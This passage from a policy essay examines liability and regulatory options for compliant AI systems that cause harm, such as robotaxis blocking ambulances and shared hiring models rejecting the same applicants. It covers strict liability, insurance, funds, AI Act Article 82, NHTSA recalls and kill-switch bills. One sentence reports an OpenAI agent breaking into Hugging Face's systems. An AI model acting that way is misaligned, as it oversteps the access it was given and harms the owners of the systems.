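An applicant wrongly rejected by a model that several employers share can find it easier to prove causation against the vendor than against any one employer. Suppose the applicant would otherwise have had a 10% chance of a job at each of ten employers. Each employer would probably have rejected the applicant anyway. But if their decisions would otherwise have been independent, the chance of at least one offer was 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the model's error probably deprived the applicant of an offer. The applicant would still need a law that makes the vendor pay for lost income. English negligence law generally does not cover purely financial loss, with exceptions such as loss caused by bad professional advice.

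### Ways to pay without proving fault

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts have long applied this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for extending it to advanced AI, because developers cannot eliminate all of the risk to digital infrastructure. Robotaxis are a weaker candidate, since driving is an everyday activity and the available figures suggest they crash less than human drivers.

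The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted contrary to its design. According to the institute's summary, victims would not have to prove a defect, which would remove the main obstacle to claims when a product worked as specified. But the law would presumably not cover one delayed ambulance or a few thousand rejected applicants, because it is limited to catastrophic harm.

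Congress is considering a broader rule. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released draft text on 2 December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That rule covers the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems much more clearly than it covers a system that met its specification. Waymo intended its cars to wait for confirmation, and an employer intends its screening model to reject applicants. A court could treat the resulting traffic jam or the repeated rejection as unintended, but "unintended" describes the model's action, which the developer had planned.

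The bill has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If a developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let a claimant hold the deployer liable instead, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

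#### Insurers who pay first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives people hurt by automated vehicles a simpler route to compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software or an update.

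The law was written for crashes. If a self-driving vehicle blocked a street and delayed an ambulance, the patient would have to persuade a court that the blockage was an accident caused by the vehicle. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding obstruction of emergency services to the events that insurers must cover. Hiring software has no equivalent compulsory insurance, and an insurer would struggle to settle a claim quickly because the employer can always say that another applicant was better.

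#### Funds and levies

A compensation fund can pay when nobody is liable. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s and pays for it with a small tax on each dose. People with listed injuries do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's product liability directive allows countries to set up similar funds for victims who cannot get compensation from any liable company, preferably without using public money.

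A levy of 10 cents on each Waymo trip would raise at least $2.6 million a year at present ridership, enough for 26 awards of $100,000. The fund could pay a fixed sum to any patient whose ambulance was blocked for more than a few minutes and who suffered a listed injury. It could also pay for a lost chance of survival without anyone having to decide which deaths the delays had caused.

A levy on trips would give operators little reason to keep streets clear, because a careful operator would pay as much per trip as a careless one. A charge for each minute that a car obstructs traffic would give them a stronger reason, though someone would have to check the companies' records. Income from this charge would vary, and the fund would need reserves for a large blackout.

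The administrators of a fund for rejected applicants would struggle to tell wrongful rejections from correct ones. The fund might do more good by paying people to review applications that a shared model had rejected everywhere, since a successful review, unlike a cash award, could lead to an interview. A charge of 10 cents on each of 5 million applications would raise $500,000, enough for 25,000 reviews at $20 each.

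| Way of paying | Patient delayed in a blackout | Applicant rejected by a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The operator pays if its cars caused the injury | The developer pays only if the law covers lost income |
| Insurer pays first | The insurer pays if obstruction counts as an accident | Would require compulsory insurance for hiring software |
| Compensation fund | Fixed sum for a recorded delay and a listed injury | A human review, or a fixed sum if the error is clear |
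| Levy to pay for the fund | A charge per trip or per minute of obstruction | A charge per application scored |

### Useful systems that liability might discourage

Companies may deploy fewer useful systems if they have to pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. The three attorneys general similarly argued in the Tesla appeal that excessive punitive damages hold back beneficial innovation. The argument is stronger against the $200 million in punitive damages than against the $43 million in compensation, because somebody bears the cost of an injury whether or not the company pays.

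The effect of full liability on robotaxis also depends on whether human drivers pay for their crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a year and avoids ten serious crashes that human drivers would have caused, each costing $1 million. If robotaxi companies and human drivers both pay in full, the fleet saves $10 million in claims. It could pay $2 million a year to patients harmed when its cars block ambulances and still be $8 million ahead. But many human drivers carry too little insurance to cover a serious injury, so imposing full liability only on robotaxis could slow their growth and lead to more crashes. Requiring human drivers to carry more insurance would address this while still compensating the patients.

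Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability for AI models might not work, could restrict open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The last effect is plausible because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself. The EU directive partly addresses the concern about open source by exempting free software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for the software's defects.

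### Losses that arrive together

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having claims at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, each with a 1% chance a year of owing €1 million for a faulty screening model. The insurer expects to pay €10 million a year. If the employers use different models with independent faults, the chance of paying more than €20 million in a year is well below 1%. If they all use the same model and its faults affect every employer at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying €1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is still €10 million a year, but few insurers could hold €1 billion in reserve for a single kind of claim.

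Insurers could exclude such losses, which would leave victims dependent on whatever the employers or the developer could pay. Insurers could also charge an employer more if many of their other customers use the same model. An employer cannot easily find out how many others share its model, but an insurer can ask all its customers. Higher premiums would encourage employers to use different models, though some might choose less accurate ones to save on premiums.

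Nuclear power offers a precedent for sharing a very large loss. American reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a common pool. The law also limits their total liability, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on further help from Congress. AI developers or robotaxi operators could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to monitor the others. The EU's product liability directive prohibits caps on what a company owes an injured person, so a European pool could guarantee payment but could not limit companies' liability for defective products.

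## What regulators can do about a compliant system

An insurer can charge more to cover a risky system, while a regulator can order the company to change it. Regulators usually have to show that the system broke a rule, which they can't do if it complies with all of them. A few of their powers instead require them to show that the system is dangerous.

### Article 82 of the AI Act, step by step

Article 82 of the EU's AI Act covers "compliant AI systems which present a risk". EU laws on lifts and electrical equipment have a similar clause, because a product can pass every test and still turn out to be dangerous.

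Imagine that a national authority suspects a widely used hiring model of rejecting the same qualified people everywhere. Going by the text on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, it would take five steps:

1. The authority evaluates whether the model complies with the act. The European Commission's *Article 79* page, which covers this step, requires "sufficient reason" to think that the model endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach, it uses the ordinary procedure and gives the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the model.
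2. If the model complies, the authority consults the public body that protects the right at stake, here probably the national equality body.
3. The authority decides whether the model still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection".
4. If it does, the authority must order the company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company has to correct every copy it has made available in the EU, not only those in one country.
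5. The authority immediately informs the other member states and the Commission. The Commission consults the company, decides whether the order was justified, and can propose different measures.

Deciding whether a compliant system is risky is largely a matter of judgement. EU market surveillance law treats a product as risky if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or foreseeable use, but the law sets no numerical threshold. A company that obeys a regulator's order pays no fine, since it has broken no rule.

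People harmed by a compliant system cannot easily start this process. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, authorities accept complaints from anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the act. A rejected applicant may have no such grounds if the model complies. The applicant could still send evidence to the authority, which could treat it as sufficient reason for an evaluation.

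### Which systems Article 82 covers, and when

Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems, and not to all of those:

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | From December 2027 | On the act's list of high-risk uses |
| AI in medical devices that need outside approval | From August 2028 | Part of a regulated product |
| Robotaxis | No | Separate EU vehicle law, which has its own procedure for serious risks |
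| AI in factory machinery | No | The EU moved it to separate machinery law in 2026 |
| Rent-setting software | No | Not on the list |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 79 and 82, which have applied since August, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements those systems must meet. An authority can hardly find that a system complies with requirements that are not yet in force, so Article 82 will probably be of no use before December 2027.

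The act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the developer later makes significant changes to its design. A developer that first sells a hiring model in November 2027 can therefore keep selling new copies of the same design without facing an order under Article 82. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

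The exemption spares companies the cost of redoing finished products, but it also gives the developer of a flawed model a reason to put off a redesign. Developers update most AI products often, so how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change.

### Harm from several compliant systems

Article 82 refers to one AI system and its operator. This works well when ten employers use the same hiring model, because a single order to the developer would correct every copy.

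It suits ten different products less well. Suppose ten vendors build their hiring software on one foundation model, and all ten products wrongly reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. If one vendor switched to an equally accurate model from another family, the share rejected by all ten would fall to about 8%, based on the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found.

The authority would therefore not have to change all ten products. But it would have to single out a vendor whose product is no worse than the other nine, and Article 82 offers no basis for choosing one. The vendor could object that its product is acceptable alone and that the other nine create the extra risk. The authority could answer that risk includes foreseeable conditions of use, and applicants will foreseeably meet the same model elsewhere. That interpretation would let it order all ten vendors to act, but no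 court has yet ruled on it.

Supervision of the ten products might also be split among several authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise products that other vendors build on that model. Unless the authorities compared results, each could examine its own vendors and find nothing unusual.

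### Recalls of vehicles that broke no standard

The American vehicle regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if a vehicle fails a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not a standard covers the defect. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that the agency can prove a defect from the vehicle's performance record alone, without identifying an engineering fault. The agency can order a recall after hearing the company's side, and the company can challenge the order in court, but companies nearly always recall vehicles voluntarily.

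Driverless cars depend heavily on the second ground because no federal standard yet covers how they drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's recall of 3,871 driving systems that might enter freeway construction zones at speed. The report's spaces for a federal standard are blank. Seven Waymo cars had driven between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. The software had either given too much weight to avoiding other hazards or not recognised the zone. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 systems had the defect, as expected when the fault is in shared software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which also cites no standard, describes an earlier defect in which cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

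Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks, far faster than owners can take ordinary cars to a garage. But a quick remedy can still be inadequate. California barred Waymo from freeways in November after more of the company's cars entered construction zones.

A recall also doesn't necessarily stop a service while a company works on the problem. When Waymo announced its school bus recall in December 2025, it refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said that its recent software fixes were enough.

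NHTSA's power over defects covers only part of what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. The agency could argue that a car which waits for an answer in a live lane has a performance defect, and a recall could change that behaviour across the fleet. But the power covers vehicles and their equipment, so it would be harder to use against a shortage of staff. The legal definition of safety also concerns accidents, and a blocked ambulance may arrive late without any accident occurring. If two operators' cars blocked the same street, NHTSA would need a separate case against each operator.

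### The letter of July 2026 and what followed

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about the cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. The agency rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings by the end of the month and warned of enforcement against those who did not address the problem.

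The letter called the failure a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term that has no consequences under American vehicle law. A formal finding of a safety defect, by contrast, would have led to a recall. The lawyer Kara Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter was not binding, named no company and set no standard of performance.

NHTSA's next steps did as much to speed up driverless cars as to restrain them. On 30 July it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It also invited comments on new safety guidance, including on emergency responders and remote assistance, and announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard. NHTSA had started work on the guidance and the standard before it sent the letter. The standard will take time, partly because the law requires objective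 tests, as NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* acknowledges. Such tests are easy to write for braking but harder to write for behaviour at a fire.

Fischer's account, published on 31 July, mentions no commitments from developers. Waymo had already started working on part of the problem, since the software in its construction zone recall also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in those zones. But in November, one of its cars tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic.

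A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would make the letter's request legally enforceable. According to Fischer, the bill would let emergency officials require driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have to set minimum performance standards within two years, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

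The Transportation Secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary national programme that could override state laws and, depending on the details, weaken the powers California used in November. City transport officials responded to NHTSA's request for comments with a letter, NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that it complied with the rules.

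The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not accept compliance as a defence. Its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, treated two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as evidence that the certification system was flawed. Compliance also meant less than it seemed to, because Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

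Broad powers do little good if a regulator waits too long to use them. The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued a warning about how pilots should respond and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when most other major regulators had already done so.

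Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they show the nose too high. The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that changed the certification system. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can control a critical function without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The law also required the FAA to revise its rules so that manufacturers assess how a change to an older design affects the whole aircraft.

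That last reform is the most relevant to robotaxis and hiring models. It makes the test cover more of the system, so a regulator has less need for a special power over products that pass. But a robotaxi company cannot examine its rivals' fleets the way an aircraft manufacturer can examine the whole aircraft.

### Duties to look for systemic risk

The EU has also tried making companies search for wider harms themselves. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health that arise from how the service works. The company must reduce the risks it finds, and independent auditors check its work. A company that doesn't assess its risks properly breaks the law and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

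Article 55 of the AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks across the EU, including risks from how people use the model, according to the amended act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the law firm Cooley notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay it or the AI Office's powers to enforce it.

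This approach could help with the ten vendors, because the developer of their shared foundation model may know that all ten build on it. However, the AI Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and mistakes in hiring may not qualify. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance always requires them to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider other risks, but have more freedom to decide that those are not systemic.

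If companies assess their own risks, the regulator doesn't have to know every product in advance, but companies have reasons to find few risks. Regulators can also prove more easily that a company failed to publish something than that its assessment was too optimistic. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not require it to judge an assessment of systemic risk. The fine was for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data.

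### Blocking a model before release

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and change liability. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

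An evaluation before release can show that a model could help someone build a weapon. It is unlikely to reveal that ten vendors will later use the model to reject the same applicants, because that harm depends on products that don't exist yet. The bills also focus on the most advanced models, which leaves out most pricing software and driving systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement of this kind works only as well as the agency that carries it out. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs six weeks to evaluate a model. The 30 evaluations would take 180 weeks, enough work for four teams working 45 weeks a year. An agency with two teams would have to approve half the models unexamined or make their developers wait.

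Private assessors could share the work, but the institute notes that, with only about five leading developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

Congress is also considering a bill that would let the government act after a system is released. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown could stop a failure that had spread through many products at once. It would also cut off hospitals and other users whose products were working, so slowing a model or suspending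 one use of it would often be safer.

### How wide the powers should be

Supporters of wide powers can point out that rules always lag behind the technology. No rule limited how many robotaxis could wait for the same staff, and a regulator that can act only on a breach cannot stop the harm while it drafts a rule. Regulators without a suitable power may also resort to informal pressure, as NHTSA did in its letter, and a company cannot appeal against a letter as it can against an order.

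Opponents can reply that companies need to know what the law requires before they invest. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, which, as Cooley explains, left companies unsure how to demonstrate compliance. Article 82 preserves some of that uncertainty even after the standards are published. A vendor could spend a year meeting them and then be ordered to change its product, while a competitor with the same flaw received no order. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones.

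The objection has less force when the order carries no fine and the danger is physical. American courts have interpreted "unreasonable risk" in vehicles for about 50 years, and engineers can often measure how likely a defect is to injure someone. There is much less agreement on when a hiring model's mistakes become an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights. Guidance with worked examples would reduce the uncertainty, though it could not list every harm that combinations of systems might cause.

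Governments could also misuse a vague power against their opponents. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software intended to influence how people vote, so a government might claim that a rival party's campaign tool threatened the public interest. The Commission's review is a safeguard against this, but Article 82 sets no fixed deadline for it, so an election could be over before the review is finished.

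An agency can more easily misuse a power to approve systems before release than a power to issue orders afterward, because it can hurt a company by delaying approval. If the agency can act only after release, the product stays in use until it issues an order and gives its reasons. But waiting until after release is a poor choice for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, because the first incident might be the catastrophe. Deadlines for the agency and a quick appeal to a court would limit the misuse of an approval requirement.

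For harms that build up more slowly, a regulator could use temporary orders. California can already restrict a robotaxi fleet immediately and hold a hearing within 21 days. An authority worried about a hiring model could require vendors to pay for human review of a sample of rejected applications for six months. The order would lapse if reviewers changed few decisions, while many changes would give the authority evidence for a permanent order.
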